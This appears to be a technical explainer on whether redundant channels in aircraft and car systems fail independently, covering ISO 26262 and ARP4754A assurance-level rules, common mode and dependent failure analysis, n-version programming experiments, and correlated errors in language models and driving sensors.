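Multiplying the failure rates of two channels doesn't give the rate at which both fail. If each channel has a random failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, Sakurai points out that the product is 10⁻¹² per hour squared, which isn't a failure rate, and calls it a common error to read it as 10⁻¹² per hour.

The calculation has to start with probabilities. The chance that one channel fails during the car's life is about 10⁻⁶ per hour × 10,000 hours, or 1 in 100. If the channels are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or about one car in 10,000. Averaged over 10,000 hours, this gives a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which matches sakurai's corrected formula, λ₁ × λ₂ × T, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the channels' failure rates and T is the lifetime.

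The correct average is 10 FIT, at the limit for ASIL D. The mistaken figure of 0.001 FIT makes the design look 10,000 times better. Even the correct average understates the failure rate of an old car, because the chance that one channel has already failed grows with age. By 10,000 hours, cars lose their second channel at a rate of about 20 FIT (2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour).

These figures assume that nobody repairs the first channel to fail. If a check every 10 hours found each failure and a mechanic repaired it at once, the lifetime probability of losing both channels would drop from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁷. The lifetime contains 1,000 of these intervals, and the probability of both channels failing in the same one is (10⁻⁵)², or 10⁻¹⁰, per interval.

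The figures also assume that the channels fail independently. If 1 in 100 of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such causes occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour and add about 10⁻⁴ to the probability that both channels fail during the car's life. Without the checks, this roughly doubles the total. With them, shared causes are about a thousand times more likely than two separate failures to disable both channels.

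### Comparison with aviation

| | ARP4754A | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers work on | The functions and items in a functional failure set | A safety requirement and the elements that carry it out |
| Lowest pairs for the strictest level | A + C, or B + B | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| Repeated division | Every set must still have one A or two Bs | Permitted, with the original ASIL kept in brackets |
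| Independence | Functional independence for FDALs, item development independence for IDALs | Sufficient independence between the elements |
| Work that joins the channels | Stays at the top level | Stays at the original ASIL |
| Targets for random failure | Don't change | Don't change |

The aviation rules differ substantially from the car rules at the strictest level, although Azevedo and colleagues describe them as slightly different. If both scales run from 0 to 4, with aviation's A and the car industry's D at the top, a pair in a car needs a total of 4, while aviation's two lowest permitted pairs both total 6. Converted level by level into aviation's letters, the car pairs become B + D, C + C and A + E, and ARP4754A accepts none of them for a catastrophic condition.

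The two standards differ more when a requirement is divided repeatedly. Under ISO 26262, an ASIL D requirement can become two at B(D), and each of those can become two at A(D). Four elements at the lowest ASIL could then share an ASIL D goal, if each could meet the original requirement alone and all four were sufficiently independent. ARP4754A does not allow the equivalent, which would be four level C elements for a level A function.

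ISO 26262 therefore relies more heavily than ARP4754A on the proof of independence. In an aviation pair, at least one channel has to be within one step of the top level, so that channel has had nearly the full scrutiny even if the two turn out to share a weakness. With B(D) + B(D), both elements are two steps below the top. This doesn't establish that cars get less scrutiny overall, because the same number on the two scales doesn't stand for the same amount of work.

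### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still current, though ISO has marked Part 9 for revision. Comments on the second working draft of Part 9 for the third edition closed on 3 March 2026, and that draft's scope still included requirements decomposition (ISO (2026)). Public comment on a later draft of Part 9, together with Parts 7 and 8, opened in the United Kingdom on 14 October 2026, according to BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*.

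On the same day, ISO (2026) opened an international ballot on the draft of Part 8. The ballot lasts 12 weeks and should end in early January 2027. The British comment period for Part 12, which covers motorcycles, closes on 7 December 2026 (BSI). In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions told readers not to expect publication before 2027. Until the new edition is published, the schemes of the 2018 edition apply.

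## What must be shown before two channels count as independent?

When engineers write a functional failure set as {brake computer, backup}, they assume that no single cause can disable both. If such a cause exists, the set really has one member and doesn't justify a lower assurance level. Aviation engineers check this assumption with a common mode analysis, and car engineers with a dependent failure analysis. In both, engineers spend most of their effort identifying what the channels share and working out what would happen if each shared item failed or contained a mistake.

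### Common mode analysis

The FAA divides the study of independence into three parts. Zonal safety analysis covers equipment installed close together, where one failure could damage several systems. Particular risk analysis covers events from outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. Common mode analysis covers mistakes in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, as well as component failures and any environmental factors not covered by the particular risk analysis.

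ARP4761A describes common mode analysis in its Appendix M. The procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Engineers write down each independence principle, meaning an assumption of independence on which the design relies to prevent a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. One might be that the alternate brakes must be independent of the brake computer.
2. They adapt a general questionnaire to the project and use it to look for shared sources of failure or error.
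3. For each source, they record the possible effects and whatever in the design prevents or limits them.
4. If the protection is inadequate, they change the design or write a new requirement, for example that the two channels must use separate power supplies.

Analysts usually use a fault tree to find which combinations of failures to check for independence. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, extract every pair of component failures that appears together in a minimal cut set and rank each pair by the size of the smallest set that contains it. In a set of two, a shared cause creates a single point of failure, so designers must address it. In a set of three, a third component must also fail, so extra protection is only advisable. In a set of four or more, a shared cause is not immediately dangerous.

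Researchers in Nanjing and Shanghai apply the questions to a flight control computer in *Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety* (2025). Its command module has two lanes, X and Y, each with a processor and a programmable gate array, and a comparator checks their outputs against each other. Three of the pairs they examine show how the reasoning goes:

- The processors in the two lanes are of the same type and work in the same environment, so they need an independence requirement.
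- The processor in lane X and the gate array in lane Y are different parts, but they are in the same module, where a shared power supply, data connection or environment could affect both. They need a requirement too.
- The gate array in lane X and another in the input/output module have different functions and separate power, data and surroundings. The researchers conclude that this pair needs no requirement.

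The third conclusion is less secure than the others. If the two gate arrays are the same model, both could contain the same chip design error, even with separate power supplies.

The researchers also point out that an analyst can miss a dependence because the relevant branches of a fault tree occur at many levels, and finding them all takes experience. A list of minimal cut sets is complete but can be very long, and it contains only basic events, so it doesn't show whether larger parts of the system are independent.

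ARP4761A provides no way to calculate the probability of a shared cause, according to *Analysis and Software Development of System Failure Probability Correction* (2025). Other industries often use the β-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction β of a component's failures also disable its redundant counterpart. The paper cites space shuttle and offshore equipment records in which common causes account for about 10% of failures. If that held for two channels that each fail with probability 1 in 10,000, both would fail together about once in 100,000 uses, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent.

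Engineers estimate β by scoring a design against tables in IEC 61508, or use a related model that needs records of simultaneous failures, which a new aircraft doesn't have. Lanzani and colleagues report that in industrial practice, engineers don't assign probabilities to common modes, because finding realistic values is impractical.

### Reducing errors and tolerating them

Certification authorities had no numerical target for protection against shared development errors, so they disagreed about how much to demand. Manufacturers complained that these differences made it slow to get an aircraft approved in several countries. One recurring dispute was whether careful development was enough, or whether the design also had to tolerate a mistake the developers had missed.

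Officials from Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada worked on a common position from February 2022 to April 2025, and their report was approved on 8 May 2025 (Transport Canada's *Certification Management Team Secretariat Task Specific Team (CMTS TST)*). It covers errors in requirements, design or implementation that could have catastrophic effects on large transport aircraft. Manufacturing, installation and maintenance errors still belong in a common mode analysis, but the officials left them for later work. They take no position on other aircraft. The European standards body EUROCAE has issued separate guidance, ED-334, on the lift and thrust system of electric aircraft that take off vertically (EUROCAE's *New Publication*).

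The Certification Management Team distinguishes error minimisation from error tolerance. Minimisation means making mistakes less likely to remain in the finished design, which is the purpose of assurance levels. Tolerance means designing the aircraft so that a remaining mistake does not have catastrophic effects, for example by adding a different second channel or a monitor. The authorities require both, and neither can replace the other.

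The rules for assigning levels accept two channels that run the same level A program, but the authorities still expect the applicant to consider what an error in that program would do and to protect against it where practical.

They accept that complete tolerance may be impossible in a system as complicated as fly-by-wire flight control, in which computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. They compare this to an engine breaking apart. On some aircraft, a fragment from one engine could always hit another, so the manufacturer takes every practical precaution and agrees with the authority on the remaining risk.

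The team uses the four kinds of independence defined in ARP4761A. Process independence, such as having someone other than the designer check the design, helps to minimise errors. Functional independence and item development independence provide tolerance to errors. Physical independence, or separate installation, generally has no effect on development errors.

### Looking for shared errors

Applicants first have to find every place where one development error could defeat an independence principle. The Certification Management Team suggests fault trees of errors, which should cover loss of function and wrong output. Applicants should list a weakness even if the design already protects against it. They should also work upwards from shared resources, because a search that starts from the accident may miss them.

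Analysts can miss errors by examining a system in too little or too much detail. If they treat a flight control computer's work as one function, they won't see that the same error could disable both the normal mode and the logic that switches to the backup mode. If they examine each filter and limiter separately, every piece may look simple and correct even though there are errors in how the pieces interact.

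For each weakness, applicants then explain which errors and effects the design covers and which it doesn't. Suppose two lanes run the same source code, translated into machine instructions by different compilers. This protects against an error in one compiler, but not against an error in the code. If two teams write separate code as well, the design covers many coding errors, but if a requirement is wrong, both programs will still implement it.

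For this reason, the authorities prefer differences at a higher level, where one measure can cover many kinds of error. The functions have to behave differently, so writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram isn't enough. A good backup function is usually simpler than the main one and relies on fewer sensors.

A monitor can also provide tolerance, but only if the error it is meant to catch can't affect the monitor's detection or response. If a monitor detects a wrong command but switches to a backup through logic that contains the same error, it gives no protection. Applicants have to state what the monitor would miss, which may depend on its thresholds, its timing or the phase of flight.

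Each added protective feature can introduce new errors. The authorities expect the benefit to outweigh this risk in systems that are already complex, because the features should make the effects of each error less serious. They give no data to support this. The brake monitors at Ibiza show why applicants have to analyse the protective features too.

If the analysis finds a gap, applicants look for a further measure that is useful and feasible, then repeat the assessment. There is no pass mark, and the team describes the assessment as inherently subjective and does not want applicants to put a number on coverage. The four authorities agree on the process and on what applicants should document, but concluded that they could not fully agree in advance on which results to accept without being too prescriptive. They therefore advise applicants to discuss the design with their own authority while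 they can still change it.

### When a shared weakness remains

When a weakness has no practical remedy, the Certification Management Team allows applicants to defend it in four ways, but doesn't count any of them as error tolerance.

Service history can support a component that many aircraft have used for a long time. The team's example is the electronics for ARINC 429, an established standard for data links between aircraft systems. The applicant has to analyse the hours flown, how similar the earlier uses were to the proposed one, any problems in service and any design changes. Service history would not normally justify a whole system.

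The authorities accept a claim that a component is simple if the applicant can demonstrate it. The applicant must use tests and analyses together to show that the component works correctly in all foreseeable conditions, which would be very hard for a large neural network. If the demonstration needs a long investigation, the authorities take that as a sign that the component is not simple. Applicants also cannot divide a complex system into small parts and call each one simple.

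Extra testing can uncover unintended behaviour, especially when engineers test the integrated system. But it only reduces the number of errors further, and doesn't protect the aircraft from an error the tests miss.

Action by the flight crew, the last possible defence, has very limited value against development errors. The crew would have to notice the problem and correct it in time, without unusual skill or strength. That may be impossible close to the ground or when the aircraft reacts quickly. Engineers also cannot show that pilots would respond correctly to an error nobody has identified, because they need a well-defined scenario to test. If they know the scenario that well, they can usually deal with it better by changing the design.

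The FAA gives more credit for crew action against failures that engineers have identified. The applicant must verify that the system provides the indication the crew needs, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to carry out the right action in time. Pilots and human factors specialists help judge this, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The applicant must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. At Ibiza, there was no instruction in the warning or the manual to reset the brake computer.

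If the action passes these checks and the workload isn't excessive, the analyst may assume the crew will perform it. If it doesn't pass, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate probabilities of crew error, so an analyst can't treat a pilot as another channel that fails once in 1,000 attempts and multiply that figure by the equipment's failure rate. Crew action also can't replace appropriate system design.

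### A worked example: losing the flaps without warning

The Certification Management Team illustrates the method with an imaginary flap controller. Flaps extend from the wings to allow slower flight, and in this example losing them without the crew knowing would be catastrophic. The controller has a command lane, which drives the motor, and a monitor lane, which has to enable the motor and reports faults to the crew. Both lanes have to release the brakes that hold the flaps in place.

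The team wants the alerts to be independent of the flap commands, and the command lane to be independent of the monitor lane. It tests these principles against possible errors, including the following:

| Possible error | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A similar mistake in the requirements for the motor command and for the cockpit alerting system | Acceptable | The functions differ, and different suppliers develop the two systems |
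| A similar software error in both lanes, so that the brakes stay on and nobody gets a fault report | Acceptable | The lanes have different functions, separately developed software and different processors |
| An error in the monitor lane's processor | Not acceptable | It could keep the brakes on and also disable the monitor that detects unresponsive flaps |
| An error in the identical interface chips of the two lanes, which send the flap position to the flight controls | Acceptable | A checksum lets the flight controls detect a corrupted position and use a safe default |
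| An error in the design of the flap lever's position sensors | Acceptable, though the design has no tolerance for it | The sensors are simple enough to test and analyse fully |

The processor error can cause the loss of both the brake release and the monitor, because both functions run on one processor. The fault tree shows these losses as two events, so an analyst who only counted events might conclude that two separate things had to go wrong. Since one error is enough, the designers have to change the architecture or add protection.

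The interface chips have a similar weakness, since the lanes use the same part. Here the team accepts it because the flight controls can detect the bad data. Channels can therefore share a component without sharing a catastrophic failure, if something outside that component contains the effect.

The result for the two lanes' software is less certain. The team says engineers should also consider shared development tools, libraries and models, but does not analyze them. The result also depends on the assumption that separate development keeps similar mistakes out of both programs. Researchers have tested this assumption by having several teams write the same program. The team presents the entries as examples of the reasoning it wants to see, not as rulings on what authorities will accept.

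### Dependent failure analysis in cars

ISO 26262 divides dependent failures into cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail, and common-cause failures, in which one event makes several elements fail. Suppose a car's cruise control and the monitor that checks it run on one processor. If the cruise control overwrites the monitor's memory, the failure cascades. If both use the same speed sensor and it gives a false reading, they have a common-cause failure.

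In the standard, freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the elements can violate a safety goal. Independence is a stronger property because it also requires that no common-cause failure can do so. The safety company exida explains that common-cause failures have no bearing on freedom from interference.

Engineers could protect the memory of both the cruise control program and its monitor, and guarantee each a share of the processor's time. If these measures stopped the programs from disrupting each other, the two would be free from interference. But they would not be independent while both relied on the same speed sensor, because a false reading could mislead both.

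Freedom from interference can be enough for running programs with different ASILs on the same computer, but not for decomposition. *Independence and Non-interference* (2009), written while ISO was preparing the first edition of ISO 26262, stressed that a function and its safety mechanism need to be independent.

Exida also warns that in Part 9 of the 2011 edition, "interference" between parts of an element means a cascading failure that spreads from a part with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. Freedom from interference has no such restriction and applies equally to two elements with the same ASIL.

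To find dependent failures, engineers look for coupling factors. *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis Using PSS*, a presentation on chip testing, defines a coupling factor as a common characteristic or relationship that makes elements' failures depend on each other. Its examples include different ways processors use a shared region of memory. The testers introduce faults, such as a memory error that the chip can't correct, and combine them with these coupling factors in hundreds of scenarios. This is experimental evidence, unlike most of the evidence in an aviation common mode analysis, but it can only reveal the effects of faults that the testers thought to introduce.

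Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source project for car software, shows what engineers look for in programs:

- Shared resources, such as libraries, the operating system, memory and processor time
- Communication, including messages that arrive late, corrupted, or at only some of the intended receivers
- Shared inputs, such as configuration data or a sensor value that one program passes to several others
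- Unintended effects, for instance when one program writes to another's memory or leaves it no processor time

If a decomposition depends on diverse software, engineers also have to consider how people developed it. The checklist covers whether the versions share a programming language, tools or staff, and even whether different staff share a social and cultural background. The questions about staff concern the same problem as item development independence in aviation. They are harder to answer than questions about memory, because no test can establish that two groups of people think differently enough.

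The standard's definitions also leave a gap for automated driving. They define a fault as an abnormal condition, but a camera and a laser scanner can both miss a pedestrian in fog while working as designed. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending dependent failure analysis to such technological shortcomings. Without that extension, engineers could find no shared fault in two channels that both give wrong results in the same weather.

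### What an assessor would ask for

An assessor who had to decide whether two channels were independent enough for lower levels would want to see:

- the hazards that depend on their independence, with loss of function and wrong output treated separately
- the requirements for each channel, with an explanation of how their behaviour differs
- an inventory of what they share, including sensors, power, processors, libraries, compilers and staff
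- the effect of a failure or mistake in each shared item, and the errors that the design does not cover
- test results or analysis showing that a failure in one channel can't spread to the other
- for a monitor, evidence that the error it guards against can't disable its detection or its response
- for each remaining weakness, the remedies that the engineers considered and their reasons for rejecting them
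- a record that they repeated the analysis after later design changes

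## Do separately built channels fail independently?

Two large university experiments tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In both, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining several programs still improved reliability on average, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

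In n-version programming, a voter compares the outputs of separately written programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

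They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions by email. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct results. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all the programs.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. Because every input represented an unusual event, they estimated that the million tests corresponded to about 20 years of service.

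The programs were good individually. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson tested independence by using each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent. They calculated about 130 such inputs in a million, but the actual number was about ten times as large. The difference was 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

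Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. Program 20 failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed 260 times but never on the same input as program 8.

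About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when the computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and didn't think the specification had caused any of the common faults.

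### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of n-version programming, criticised the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said that students had written the programs through a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average only 0.07% of the time, lower than any rate the UCLA group had published. They agreed that their procedures weren't adequate for life-critical software, but said nobody had shown that better procedures would reduce coincident failures. Even a participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that caused failures coinciding with those of a student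 who had none.

Avizienis and his colleagues also cited their later experiment, in which six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted similar faults instead of coincident failures. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had caused failures on the same inputs. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

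A NASA-led experiment provides better evidence on this point, because it used a development method close to UCLA's and one of the critics took part. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs. The researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system fails only when a majority of programs give similar wrong answers, because otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Which view is right depends on the application. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, a disagreement turned the signals red, which is safe. Flight controls have to keep working, so detecting a disagreement is not enough if the system then gives no answer.

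The programs in the experiment were short, and Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other applications. They also didn't conclude that n-version programming was useless. On average, groups of three programs with majority voting failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs.

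*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that these are averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. An engineer therefore can't use the average improvement to justify a lower assurance level for a particular pair of channels. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in requirements.

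### Why some inputs defeat both channels

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, NASA, 1985) explains mathematically why programs written by separate teams can fail together. Its model assumes that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Imagine all the programs that teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x). In operation, nobody knows which input will come next, so the result has to be averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs:

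P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², is the product of the two channels' failure probabilities. The second term can't be negative, so this product never overestimates the chance that both fail.

Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest:

- One channel fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³.
- Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.
- Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities would give 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low.

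If the first channel has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second channel has a 1 in 10 chance of failing instead of 1 in 1,000. Even with a third channel, the chance that all three fail would be 10⁻⁵. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if θ, the probability that a separately built channel fails on a given input, is the same for practically every input, which seems unlikely for any real problem.

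Keeping two teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently, because failures in this model can be correlated even though the teams don't communicate or copy one another's mistakes.

Engineers can't use the formula to calculate the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ would take many programs written to the same specification. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might produce, so a particular pair may be better or worse.

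### Choosing methods that find different inputs hard

If the two teams use different methods, they may also have trouble with different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. Methods A and B now have separate difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

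The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair is more reliable than independent channels would be.

The earlier example can be changed so that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, with θ still 0.1 on those inputs and zero elsewhere. Each channel still fails with probability 10⁻³, but the chance of losing both depends on how far the two sets overlap:

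| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | P(both fail) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | 0 |

The pair is as reliable as two independent channels only if the overlap is 1% or less. Cutting the overlap from 100% to 50% only halves the risk that both fail, so engineers need strong evidence that the channels differ before multiplying their failure probabilities.

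Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative in data from another experiment, though they call the second case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Choosing a more different method may also mean choosing a worse one overall. If programs built with method B fail much more often than those built with method A, a pair of A programs could be more reliable than a mixed pair.

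They apply the same reasoning to channels with different functions, such as two reactor protection systems that measure different physical quantities. Different sensors make it less likely that one physical fault will disable both systems, but the designers of both may still have found the same situations difficult. This supports the aviation authorities' preference for differences in function and their decision to assess the protection qualitatively.

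### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model replaces the difficulty function with β, the fixed fraction of shared failures. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 10⁻³ and β = 10%, the shared causes contribute 10⁻⁴ and the coincidences less than 10⁻⁶. The total is almost the same as in the Eckhardt–Lee example, where, if one channel failed, the other had a 1 in 10 chance of failing too.

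When β is this large, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, whereas an independent pair would become a hundred times more reliable. The model is easy to use, but its result depends almost entirely on β.

For software, a single value may not describe how often programs fail together, even within one set of programs. In the Knight–Leveson data, program 20 failed on every input that program 8 failed on, while program 24 failed on none of them. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe coincident errors, because the chance of such errors probably varies with the input.

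### A complex channel beside a simple one

Multiplying is justified for one kind of pair. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the protection systems of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the United Kingdom. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor by itself.

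Let channel A be the complex one and p_A the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that no design fault would ever cause it to fail in a critical way, however long it operated. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect.
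2. Nobody knows how an imperfect B would behave, so they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect as a whole, regardless of the demand. For given values of p_A and p_B, learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on the next demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This avoids the problem of hard inputs, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every input that makes A fail. But the bound doesn't apply to two ordinary channels. If p_B were the probability that B fails on a given input, the third step would be invalid, because a failure of B would suggest that the input was hard.

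In practice, assessors have to estimate p_A and p_B, and a doubt about one can affect the other. If A fails in testing, for example, the engineers may have misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. If P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the two channels when there is no such fault, the bound becomes:

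P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

In the example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², so the total, C + P_A × P_B, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels until P_A and P_B were each 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because C would not change. The value of C is a judgement, influenced by a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems.

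The two channels need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can estimate P_A by testing channel A on demands that are statistically representative of real use. According to Littlewood and colleagues, about 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that P_A is at most 10⁻³, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. The evidence that channel B is perfect includes a very simple design, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and tests without failures, since a single failure would disprove perfection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

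The bound requires only that channel A's failure probability can be estimated, so A could be a neural network, provided that testers can choose realistic demands. Engineers would have to be able to plausibly claim that channel B is perfect, which suggests using simple conventional logic for B.

### False activation

An added channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these false activations separately because one channel can cause them alone. The rate of false activations from channel B is the probability that B is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect B would activate unnecessarily. Channel A's reliability doesn't reduce this rate.

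They obtain similar formulas for a monitor that checks a complex channel:

- Rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1
- Rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

F_A is the complex channel's failure rate, and F_B2 is the monitor's false-alarm rate if it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. P_B1 and P_B2 are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures and at avoiding false alarms, respectively. M₁ and M₂ account for anything the two channels share, such as sensors. To compare designs, engineers multiply the rate of each kind of error by its severity and add the results.

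If P_B1 is 10⁻³, the monitor reduces undetected failures about a thousandfold, except those caused by shared mechanisms. When a false alarm would have very serious consequences, P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A value near 10⁻³ could be enough if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

A perfect monitor can still do harm if its designers chose the wrong condition to check. On 12 May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor triggered a reset that blanked their instrument displays for a while. The monitor worked as specified. Its designers had taken roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty data connection, but the plane really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the choice of condition as a question of reliability, separate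 from the monitor's perfection.

### Correlated errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

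This shows that when two models are both wrong, they tend to make the same mistake. That matters for a voter, which can't detect an error when the models agree on a wrong answer. The quantity in the Eckhardt–Lee formula is how often both are wrong, which this doesn't show.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between the errors of any two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

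Language models have also revived interest in n-version programming by making extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The results above are a reason to test these versions for coincident failures. Those results concern answers and forecasts, though, so they don't give a failure rate for programs or sensors.

### Correlated errors in sensors

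Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide a measurement closer to the question of two channels. They ran two neural networks on the same recorded driving scenes. One used only cameras and the other only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. For each of 187,544 objects, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, they recorded whether both networks, one of them or neither had detected it. The table shows the miss rates these counts imply, and how often both networks would miss an object if their misses were independent:

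| Distance from the car | Camera network misses | LiDAR network misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Distance explains part of the dependence, since both networks have trouble detecting far objects. But in every distance band, the two still miss the same object more often than independence predicts, and within 10 metres they do so nearly 1.8 times as often. The sensors complement each other to some extent. The camera network was the only one to detect 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with just 2.9% of trucks.

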